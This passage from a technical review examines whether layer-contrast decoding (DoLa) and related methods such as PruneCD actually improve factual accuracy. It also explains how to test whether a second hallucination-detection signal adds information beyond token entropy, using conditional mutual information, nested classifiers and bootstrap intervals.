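Da Silva and colleagues then produced a similar gain without any layer contrast. They took the ordinary final-layer logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose to 0.615, almost exactly the score DoLa had achieved without the softmax. The same change raised MC2 on all ten models they tested.

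The flaw may also explain an odd result in the original paper. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted the final layer of LLaMA-7B only with layer 0, the word embedding, MC2 still reached 61.7%, compared with 63.8% for the full method. No attention has taken place at layer 0, so each state depends only on the current token and can't contain a tempting wrong answer to the question, the way the early layer does in the Seattle example. A score that rewards length would still produce a gain.

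None of this affects the answers the models generated themselves, because greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token at each step, and applying a softmax doesn't change which token scores highest.

### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa with the corrected scoring on ten models: LLaMA-7B, two sizes each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and one model each from the Pythia, Mistral and OLMo families. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers, then six filter strengths with the best range. They reported the combination with the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA or the highest accuracy on FACTOR, so any bias from this selection would favor DoLa.

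| Model | MC1, plain → DoLa | MC2, plain → DoLa | FACTOR, plain → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
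| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia, which have the oldest designs in the table, improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR. Most other scores either fell or changed by no more than a point.

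The loss on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model is uncertain, because an appendix gives a lower MC1 without DoLa, 0.36, which would make DoLa's 0.37 a small gain. The loss on the 72-billion model also appears in the appendix, but it is smaller at the filter's standard strength of 0.1, where MC2 falls only to 0.60.

LLaMA-7B's corrected score of 0.52 comes from a run with the filter switched off, and seven of the ten models got their best MC1 that way. With the filter at its standard strength, LLaMA-7B has an MC1 of 0.25, slightly below its score without DoLa, and an MC2 of 0.44. The filter probably lowers the scores because the reference answers contain words the model would not have chosen, and it penalizes a true answer for a single such word. A multiple-choice test of DoLa without the filter is therefore weak evidence of how well the full method works when a model writes text.

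To find out why DoLa failed, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the true and false answers through the layers. In many of the models, both answers had very low probabilities in most layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. If Olympia and Seattle both have a probability of 0.0001 in the early layer, the contrast divides their final-layer probabilities by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

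They could not establish why models differ in this respect. They suspected the second training stage of many recent models, which uses higher-quality text and smaller updates. But OLMo already showed the late jump after 100 billion tokens of training, well before its second stage. Differences in architecture did not explain the pattern either.

Da Silva and colleagues showed that DoLa does not reliably improve multiple-choice scores. They did not test written answers, because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models used to score them, so their study does not challenge the 2023 results on those answers.

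### Early predictions that are almost uniform

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that the early layers of a newer model provide little useful information. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and compared its final distributions with the early ones that DoLa used. The final distributions had an average entropy of 2.0 bits. The early ones averaged 16.95 bits, close to the maximum of 16.97 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The top 25 tokens in the early and final layers had an average of only 0.43 tokens in common.

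If the early layer's next-token distribution were exactly uniform, DoLa would choose the same token as greedy decoding, apart from the effect of the repetition penalty. If the distribution is almost uniform, DoLa can choose a different token only when two tokens are nearly tied for most likely.

The divergence rule did not help find a better layer. On TruthfulQA, it always picked layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. In this model, the divergence mostly measured how unfinished a prediction was, so the rule picked the lowest candidate layer regardless of the word. Chuang and colleagues had found that the selected layer varied far more in LLaMA-7B.

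Yu and colleagues' remedy is to obtain the weaker prediction in another way. PruneCD skips a few layers in the middle of the network but still runs the ones after them, including the last layers, which sharpen the distribution. This works because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so the model can still produce sensible output when some updates are missing. PruneCD then subtracts a multiple of the weaker prediction:

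$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pruned}}(v)$$

DoLa's score corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. PruneCD sets $\lambda$ to 1 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question sets. The researchers chose which layers to skip by removing one layer at a time and finding those whose removal lowered MC1 the most on TruthfulQA validation questions. On average, the pruned model's predictions had an entropy of 3.3 bits and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's.

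These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: informative | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true × informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
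| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

Much of PruneCD's apparently huge improvement on written answers, where it scored 79.0, may come from a change in how the model refuses to answer. Yu and colleagues report that PruneCD often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason for its uncertainty, and the automatic judges counted such answers as both true and informative. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consist of factual questions, PruneCD gained less than one point over greedy decoding. Its four-point gain in mathematics is more convincing, although better arithmetic is not evidence that it recovers facts.

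DoLa raised the combined score on written answers by 15 points, about as much as on the original LLaMA models. That is surprising if its early layer's predictions are almost uniform. The repetition penalty may explain the gain. The TruthfulQA prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and common implementations of the penalty count words in the prompt as already used, so the penalty alone could discourage refusals. Chuang and colleagues varied the penalty on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding, but they report no such test on TruthfulQA.

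### Other layers, other tasks and better contrasts

Layer contrast might work better if DoLa compared different layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces DoLa's divergence rule for choosing layers with one based on attention. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) measured disagreement between layers and got its best results with layers 10 to 21 and its worst with all layers. The choice of layers can therefore matter for some scores. It made little difference to DoLa in Da Silva and colleagues' tests, though they tried only four ranges per model.

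DoLa's results are no more consistent outside multiple-choice questions, which weakens another defence, that such questions are the wrong test. Ranade cites an earlier study in which DoLa lowered the combined score for written TruthfulQA answers on Mistral-7B from 53.8% to 42.9%. Yu and colleagues found that it raised the same score from 59.8% to 71.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, but lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 73.7% to 71.0%. The model versions and prompts may differ, but DoLa's effect can change sign between such similar models, so it needs testing on each one.

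Researchers have also applied DoLa to audio and vision models. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa gave inconsistent results on three audio models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, and sometimes did worse than greedy decoding. Methods that altered the audio input generally helped more. *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* (2026) gives DoLa an average score of 55.9 on the vision model LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 57.7 for a newer method that refines predictions within and between layers.

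A third group of researchers accepts the criticism and looks for a better contrast. PruneCD is one example, and other methods measure entropy across layers. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the comparison prediction by suppressing attention to certain words. The survey *Beyond Tokens* describes a method that extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) objects that DoLa and several successors adjust every step the same way, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong.

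Ranade's TRACE has been tested more widely than the other methods, on three benchmarks and 15 models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. It uses the score of every possible answer at every layer to choose between relying on a later layer, returning to an earlier one and reversing the model's preference. With the same settings throughout, it improved on ordinary scoring in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 12 points in MC1.

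That is much more consistent than DoLa's record, but the result has two weaknesses. TRACE can only choose among existing answers, so the experiments don't show whether it would help a model write true ones. And for six of the models, one of its rules ranks the answers by their scores at layer 0, where the representations of the answer's words don't yet contain any information from the question. Any gain from this rule therefore probably comes from the wording of the answers. A simple classifier had already identified many of the correct answers on TruthfulQA from wording alone.

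### Confident errors in instruction-tuned models

The original tests of layer contrast used base models. Most people use instruction-tuned models, and the tuning makes layer contrast harder to apply. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

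They also tracked confident answers through the layers of Mistral-7B. For the first 85% of the network, the top two tokens had almost equal logits. The gap between them then grew to more than 4 within three layers, which makes the top token over 50 times as probable as the runner-up. This happened for both right and wrong answers, so a late rise did not help tell them apart when the model was confident.

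When Mistral-7B made a confident error, the correct token was rarely close behind, and in over 35% of cases it ranked below 50th. A token ranked that low will almost never pass DoLa's filter.

Huang and colleagues tested DoLa itself on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 4,422 questions. Confident errors fell by 8.3%, from 324 to 297, while the model kept 97.1% of its correct answers. This was the largest reduction among the methods that kept at least 97% of correct answers. Voting among ten sampled answers removed 6.8% of confident errors, and an entropy threshold removed 4.8%.

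Even the 8.3% may overstate how many answers DoLa corrected, because it includes answers that stayed wrong but whose probability fell below 0.95. If the model answered about half of the questions correctly, as it did on the full question set, the 2.9% of correct answers lost would be about 65 answers, more than twice the 27 confident errors removed. DoLa may have offset some of this loss by correcting less confident errors, which the comparison does not count.

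## How can one test whether a second signal adds information?

Layer contrast rarely helps newer models choose better words, but it might still help to predict which of their answers are wrong. To test whether it adds anything to token entropy, one has to compare predictions based on entropy alone with predictions based on both signals.

### Conditional mutual information

Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $A$ and $B$ be two signals. The conditional mutual information between $Y$ and $B$, once $A$ is known, is

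$$I(Y;B\mid A) = \sum_{a,b,y} p(a,b,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid a,b)}{p(y\mid a)} = H(Y\mid A) - H(Y\mid A,B)$$

Here $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when one knows $A$. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;B\mid A)$ is zero exactly when the error rate among answers with the same value of $A$ does not depend on $B$.

Conditional mutual information is the drop in the lowest achievable average log loss when a detector can use signal $B$ as well as $A$. A detector that assigns probability $q$ to the actual outcome has a log loss of $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0.15 bits when $q$ is 90% and 3.3 bits when $q$ is 10%. With $A$ alone, the lowest average loss is $H(Y\mid A)$, which a detector achieves by forecasting the true error rate for each value of $A$. With both signals, the lowest average loss is $H(Y\mid A,B)$. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic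 Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this relationship and uses it to decide which feature, such as a medical test, is worth acquiring next.

Here is an invented set of 1,000 answers. "High" contrast means that a score computed from layer contrast suggests an error.

| Token entropy | Layer contrast | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 500 | 50 | 10% |
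| Low | High | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| High | Low | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| High | High | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The best forecasts and their losses are:

| What the detector knows | Error rates it forecasts | Log loss, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 30% for every answer | 0.8813 |
| Entropy | 15% if low, 52.5% if high | 0.7652 |
| Contrast | 18.6% if low, 56.7% if high | 0.7808 |
| Both | 10%, 40%, 40% and 65% | 0.7126 |

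Token entropy alone provides 0.8813 − 0.7652 ≈ 0.116 bits of information, and layer contrast alone provides 0.100 bits. Once entropy is known, contrast adds 0.7652 − 0.7126 ≈ 0.053 bits, about half of what it provides alone. Entropy adds 0.068 bits when contrast is already known. The AUROC rises from 0.714 with entropy alone to 0.774 with both.

An estimate made this way from a finite sample can't be negative, so even a useless signal will seem to add a little information. For two yes-or-no signals and 1,000 answers, the average spurious gain is about 0.0014 bits. This gain grows quickly with the number of values a signal can take, and a hidden state with thousands of entries can appear to explain every error in the sample.

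### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Contrast provides 0.100 bits alone but only 0.053 once entropy is known. The difference of 0.048 bits (the figures are rounded) equals the information the two signals share minus any information they provide only in combination, so they may share more than 0.048 bits.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the two effects, now called partial information decomposition. It divides the total information in two signals into four parts. The redundant part $R$ is available from either signal, the unique parts $U_A$ and $U_B$ are each available from only one, and the synergistic part $S$ requires both. These parts satisfy

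$$I(Y;A) = R + U_A, \qquad I(Y;B) = R + U_B, \qquad I(Y;B\mid A) = U_B + S$$

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives $R - S$, so the 0.048 bits are the redundancy minus the synergy.

The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or function. Suppose the four combinations of high or low entropy and high or low contrast are equally common, and an answer is wrong exactly when one signal is high and the other is low. The error rate is then 50% at either level of either signal, so each signal alone provides 0 bits of information about whether an answer is wrong. Together they provide 1 bit, which is enough to identify every error.

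Real signals are unlikely to be this neat, but milder synergy is plausible. Token entropy is also high when a model can phrase a right answer in many ways. A signal that measured only this freedom of phrasing would show which high-entropy answers are probably harmless, even if it couldn't predict errors by itself. A researcher who discarded every signal with an AUROC near 0.5 before testing combinations would miss it.

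The equations do not determine all four parts. In the invented table, the redundancy could be anywhere from 0.048 to 0.100 bits without making any part negative. At the lower end, all the information that contrast adds is unique to it, and at the upper end, all of that information is synergy. Determining the parts requires a further definition, and the proposed definitions differ.

Williams and Beer define redundancy by looking at each outcome separately. They take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two signals provide about wrong answers, do the same for right answers, and average the results. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use a later definition, by Bertschinger and colleagues, that starts from unique information. It considers every joint distribution that preserves each signal's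 own relation to the outcome, and finds the one in which $B$ adds least to $A$. What $B$ adds there is its unique information. Applied to the invented table, the two definitions give, in bits:

| | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Unique to entropy | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Unique to contrast | 0 | 0.006 |
| Synergistic | 0.053 | 0.047 |

The definitions can disagree much more than this. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, points out that Williams and Beer's measure can find redundancy between independent sources. For example, if the target is the result of two fair coin tosses and each source reveals a different toss, the measure counts 1 bit as redundant. Some researchers therefore require the redundancy in such cases to equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here.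 Kolchinsky reports that this requirement is controversial too.

No new formula can settle the whole dispute. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that any definition of the decomposition must give up at least one of three properties of ordinary information. The properties are that the parts are never negative, that they stay the same when someone relabels the values, and that they obey the chain rule, by which information about two outcomes equals information about the first plus information about the second once the first is known.

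Estimating the parts from real data requires further choices. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) divided the information that 26 models drew from images and text. They restricted the analysis to multiple-choice questions, replaced one input with noise to estimate what the model would predict from the other, and set a threshold below which they treated a prediction as a guess. They measured information about the model's own prediction, whether or not it was correct, so their results don't show which signals predict errors.

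Conditional mutual information equals $U_B + S$ under every definition, so it is enough for deciding whether a second signal is worth adding. The decomposition matters more for deciding how to combine the signals, since a detector that only adds the two scores would miss the exclusive-or pattern.

### Nested classifiers

True error rates are unknown in practice, so researchers have to estimate them by training classifiers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one classifier on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with a new representation. They then subtract the first score from the second. The two classifiers are nested, meaning that the larger one can reproduce the smaller one by ignoring the new input. For two hallucination signals, the larger classifier could be the logistic regression

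$$\log\frac{p(\text{wrong})}{1-p(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 AB$$

and the smaller one would keep only $\beta_0 + \beta_1 A$. The product $AB$ allows the effect of one signal to depend on the other, which is what the exclusive-or case needs.

Comparing the two signals separately can understate how much the second adds to the first. Hewitt and colleagues measured how well the layers of ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech. The second contextual layer beat the word embeddings by 0.16 bits when each was used alone, but added 0.20 bits when combined with them. The separate comparison gave a lower figure because the layer lacked some information that the embeddings supplied.

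A second signal is often a trained probe. A probe's scores are more accurate on its own training answers than on new ones, so a classifier trained on those scores will give the probe too much weight. Out-of-fold stacking avoids this. The researcher divides the training answers into, say, five folds, trains the probe on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. The combining classifier, or stacker, is trained on these scores. The researcher then tests it on answers that were not used to train it or any probe.

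Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used this design on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Their detector removes influential words from a question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. They combined it with SelfCheckGPT, which here sampled 20 more answers and measured how often they contradicted the first. The combination had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT, the better single detector. Combining their detector with a probe of hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.014 over the better of those two.

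Tong and colleagues computed their own signal on three models, and the SelfCheckGPT result was the same for each. But all three comparisons used the same generated answers and SelfCheckGPT scores, so they are not independent confirmations. A similar test on ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, showed no gain, which suggests that whether two signals complement each other can depend on the kind of question.

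Randomly splitting answers into training and test sets is safe only if the answers are unrelated. If paraphrases of one question appear in both sets, a probe can learn from the training set that the model got that question wrong and apply this to the test set. Token entropy is a single number and carries little information about which question was asked, so the leak favours the richer signal and makes it look complementary. The remedy is to keep all answers about the same question, person or source document in the same set. Tong and colleagues grouped answers by person in their main ScientistQA tests, but not when they tested combined signals.

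### Is the gain larger than chance?

A researcher can test the gain in log loss or the gain in AUROC, and the choice matters. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) simulated studies of 500 patients in which a new medical marker was added to an established one. They compared the likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the model with both markers fits the outcomes better, with DeLong's test, a common test for a difference between two AUROCs. Both tests had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

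When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should, and DeLong's test did so less than 1% of the time. Because DeLong's test was so conservative, it often missed useful markers. In one setting with a moderately useful marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in about 60% of simulations and DeLong's test in about 10%. DeLong's test also detected useful markers less often as the established marker became stronger. A small or statistically insignificant gain in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the second signal is redundant, particularly when the first is already good.

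Vickers and colleagues fitted and tested their models on the same data, which partly explains why DeLong's test failed. They recommend using the likelihood-ratio test to assess significance and AUROC on separate data to describe the gain. That works for a few simple signals, but a probe of a hidden state has too many parameters for the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, so held-out data are essential.

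A paired bootstrap on a held-out set shows how uncertain the gain is. The researcher draws answers at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, computes both detectors' AUROCs on it and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% interval for the gain. Both detectors are scored on the same resampled answers because an unusually hard sample tends to lower both AUROCs, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. When several answers concern the same question, the researcher should resample whole questions.

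Scores from cross-validation folds need more care because the folds share training data, so the scores are not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 97% of 210 biomedical studies had ignored this dependence. In their simulations of equally good models, two standard tests gave false positives about 19% of the time with ten folds, instead of 5%. Repeating the ten-fold procedure 30 times raised the rate to 77%. Out-of-fold scores are fine for training a stacker, but a single untouched test set is safer for measuring the final gain.

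Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give an unusually complete example of a reported interval in *Grounding Probes*. They studied answers and summaries written from supplied documents, so the errors are failures of faithfulness to those documents. Their probe runs the documents, the question and the finished response through a separate language model. A logistic regression then uses that model's middle-layer states to predict whether the response contains unsupported content. They averaged the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a classifier trained to mark unsupported passages in the text.

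On 2,700 test responses, LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864 and the average had 0.924, a gain of 0.060 (paired bootstrap interval 0.050 to 0.070). This is good evidence that the probe adds information to LettuceDetect on this benchmark. The probe alone reached 0.894, so adding LettuceDetect to the probe gains only 0.030, and Rathmayr and colleagues report no interval for that gain.

The interval may also be too narrow, because the benchmark pairs each source document with responses from six models, and Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have resampled single responses instead of documents. They also used the test responses to choose the weights of the average and the best of eight pairings. They estimated that this selection inflated the AUROC by only about 0.002.

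Pooling the six models made every detector look better because some models hallucinated far more often than others (9% to 56% of responses), so a detector can score well partly by recognising which responses come from the worse models. Pooling doesn't explain the gain from combining detectors, though. When AUROC is computed for each model separately and then averaged, it is 0.826 for LettuceDetect, 0.857 for the probe and 0.896 for the combination. The gain over LettuceDetect is 0.070, slightly larger than on the pooled set, and the combination beats both components on all six models.

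### Overlap and selective answering

To see which errors the second signal catches, which a bootstrap interval doesn't show, a researcher can set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate and count the errors caught by both, by only one or by neither. The number that only the second detector catches means little unless it is compared with the number that random flags would catch.

In the invented table, entropy flags 210 of the 300 errors. Of the 600 low-entropy answers, 100 have high contrast, and 40 of those are errors that entropy missed. Flagging 100 low-entropy answers at random would catch 15 errors on average. Contrast does much better than chance, but it also adds 60 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system does with a flag.

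A selective-answering curve shows the consequences for a system that can decline to answer. The researcher ranks the answers by predicted risk, lets the system give only the safest ones, and plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. For the invented table, the curve passes through these points:

| Share answered | Error rate, entropy alone | Error rate, both signals |
|---|---|---|
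| 50% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 80% | 24.4% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

When the system answers 60% of questions, adding contrast to entropy doesn't change the number of errors. Entropy alone selects the 600 low-entropy answers, of which 90 are wrong. Both signals together select the 500 safest answers and 100 from the two groups with a 40% error rate, and again 90 are wrong. Contrast would therefore be no use to a system that always answers 60% of questions, but a researcher who checked only that point would be wrong to call it redundant.

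At 100% the curves always meet, because the detector has not changed any answers; only tests of whole decoders can show a gain there.

### Gains that do not come from a new kind of evidence

A larger feature vector can produce a gain by itself. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had up to 5,120 inputs before the team reduced them to 512. At the default settings, the largest version reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training responses but only 0.801 on the test responses. Testing on held-out data reveals this memorisation, but a larger vector may still score higher there because it gives the classifier more ways to represent the first signal. One control is to shuffle the second signal among answers with similar values of the first and train again. Any gain that remains can't come from a link between the second signal and the errors. Another control is to pad the baseline with repeated copies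 of a single signal, as Yang and colleagues did for TriLens.

A recoding of the first signal can also appear to add information. Suppose errors are common when a signal is either very low or very high, and rare in between. A logistic regression on the signal alone will predict errors poorly, but adding the square of the signal will improve it greatly. The square's conditional mutual information is still zero, because it contains nothing that was not already in the signal. Hewitt and colleagues explain such gains with the idea of usable information, which is the information that a particular family of classifiers can extract. Recoding a signal can make more of its information usable. The researcher should therefore give the baseline a flexible classifier, such as a decision-tree ensemble, before crediting the second signal.

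To test whether their detector was only recoding the model's original preference between two candidate answers, Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on that preference alone. The classifier's AUROC on ScientistQA averaged 0.588 over three models, compared with 0.864 for the full detector.

That makes a simple recoding unlikely, but it doesn't show that the improvement depends on removing influential words. When Tong and colleagues removed random words instead, the AUROC for the Llama model fell only from 0.908 to 0.889, still far above the 0.653 from the original preference alone. They note that random words sometimes influence the answer too, and that the detector also includes features that don't depend on removing words. The choice of words mattered more for the Qwen model, where removing random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.780.

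When two detectors measure the same underlying uncertainty, each with its own random noise, the second still adds information because averaging them cancels some of the noise. For example, if the underlying uncertainty is 1.5 standard deviations higher for wrong answers, and the noise in each detector varies as much as the uncertainty itself, the AUROC rises from 0.77 with one detector to 0.81 with two. A perfect measurement would reach 0.86.

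Conditional mutual information can be positive even when the second detector has not found a new kind of error. To check for this, a researcher can measure the first signal again. For semantic entropy, that would mean sampling another ten answers. If the extra samples help as much as the second signal does, there is no reason to think that the second signal contains a different kind of evidence.

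Leakage can also come from the researcher's choices. If a researcher tries every layer, threshold and pairing on the test answers and reports the best result, the comparison will tend to favour the method with more settings. Rathmayr and colleagues counted about 944 configurations that had been scored on their test set, and checked for the resulting bias by choosing a configuration on one random half of the set and scoring it on the other. Many papers don't disclose how many settings were tried.

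Answer length is another possible explanation, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error and many signals vary with length. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test set, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. It worked mainly on question answering (0.712) and was close to chance on summaries. When they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. They did not repeat this check for the combined detector. The simplest control is to include length in the baseline, so that the gain measured for the second signal excludes what length already predicts.

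Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, show that such a baseline can predict hallucinations about as well as attention signals do. They studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the position of an object's name in the caption predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.832, because invented objects tend to come late. Two attention-based signals scored 0.814 and 0.834.

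Chen and colleagues then removed the sentences before an object's name and measured how the signals changed. After they accounted for the loss of content, position explained 93% of the drop in one attention signal and 98% in the other. When they asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and the performance of both signals fell to near chance. If the baseline had left out position, these signals would have looked like valuable internal evidence.

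### Why low correlation is not enough

Weak correlation between two signals' scores does not show that the signals are complementary, though researchers sometimes argue that it does. A random number, for example, is uncorrelated with token entropy but adds no information. Correlation also measures only linear relationships. If a signal is spread symmetrically around zero, its square has zero correlation with it, even though the signal completely determines the square.

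A second signal can add information even if it is highly correlated with the first. The two may agree on most answers but differ on a few where the second detects errors that the first misses. The second signal adds information if the part of it that the first can't predict is related to the errors, and the correlation between the signals doesn't measure that relationship.

Chen and colleagues' results include both cases. They started with a logistic regression on word position and added groups of signals one after another, training on 5,000 images and testing on 5,000 others. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC when errors are rare.

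| Signals in the classifier | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + two attention signals | 0.53 |
| + two signals comparing image and text states | 0.61 |
| + one logit-lens signal | 0.66 |
| + token entropy and negative log-likelihood | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues do not consider the first step in the table a real gain. The two signals that compare image and text states had correlations of at least 0.69 with the attention signals and at least 0.70 with word position, yet adding them raised the score by 0.08, the largest increase in the table. Token entropy and negative log-likelihood were much less correlated with word position, at most 0.43, but raised the score less, by 0.05.

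The size of each step depends on which predictors came before it, so the steps do not rank the signals by value. Entropy was added last, after six other predictors, and might have contributed more if it had come earlier. Chen and colleagues also found that the size of each step varied between models. Still, the comparison shows that a table of correlations can't replace the nested test.

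## Does layer contrast tell us anything that entropy does not?

Layer contrast compares two distributions, while token entropy uses only one, so contrast could contain information about errors that entropy lacks. In the most direct test so far, contrast added almost nothing to a detector that already had entropies from every layer. There is less evidence on whether it adds anything to the final layer's entropy alone.

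### The terms that the two signals share

One can write the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which DoLa uses to pick its early layer, entirely in terms of entropies. Expanding the logarithms in its definition gives

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) = H(r) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)$$

where $r$ is again the average of the two distributions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use this form to measure how late in the network a prediction settles.

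The term $H(p_L)$ is the token entropy. If the early layer's entropy $H(p_\ell)$ is also known, the only new term is $H(r)$, which depends on how much the two layers' distributions overlap.

Here are four invented cases with two possible words, Canberra and Sydney. Each pair of probabilities gives Canberra first.

| Early layer | Final layer | Early entropy, bits | Final entropy, bits | Divergence, bits |
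|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |

Each layer's entropy is the same in the top two rows, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.53 bits when the layers favour different words. So knowing every layer's entropy is not enough to determine the divergence. In the bottom two rows, the divergence stays the same while the final layer's entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. Swapping the two layers doesn't change the divergence, so it can't distinguish a prediction that became certain from one that lost its certainty.

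In practice, the divergence can vary only slightly when the layer being compared with the final one is near either end of the network. If an early layer is exactly uniform over Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the divergence is 0.9999 bits when the final layer is certain of one token and 0.9997 bits when it has four equally likely tokens. Yu and colleagues found early layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were almost this uniform. Near the output, each layer's distribution is usually close to the final one, so the divergence approaches zero. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the divergence between neighbouring layers similarly dropped to nearly zero after about the 18th layer.

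### One value per step or one value per candidate

If Canberra and Sydney swap places in both layers of the second row, the entropies and the divergence stay the same. Each of these signals gives one value for the whole step, so neither indicates which word a decoder should choose.

DoLa's log-ratio, $\log p_L(v)/p_\ell(v)$, scores each candidate separately. In the second row, Canberra's probability grows ninefold, which gives it a score of 3.2 bits, while Sydney scores −3.2 bits. After the swap, these scores are exchanged. The divergence averages similar logarithms over the vocabulary, so it does not show which words gained probability.

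The log-ratio can rank words because it has a separate value for each candidate, but the ranking can be wrong. After the swap, Sydney gets the high score and is still the wrong answer. The final-layer probability also has a value for each candidate, so the log-ratio helps a decoder only if it adds information beyond that probability, not just beyond entropy.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that word-specific and general signals are useful in different cases, though it compared two models instead of two layers. A second model processed the first model's answers. The probability it gave to the specific words in an answer was most useful when the first model was confidently wrong, while its average entropy was most useful on retrieval tasks.

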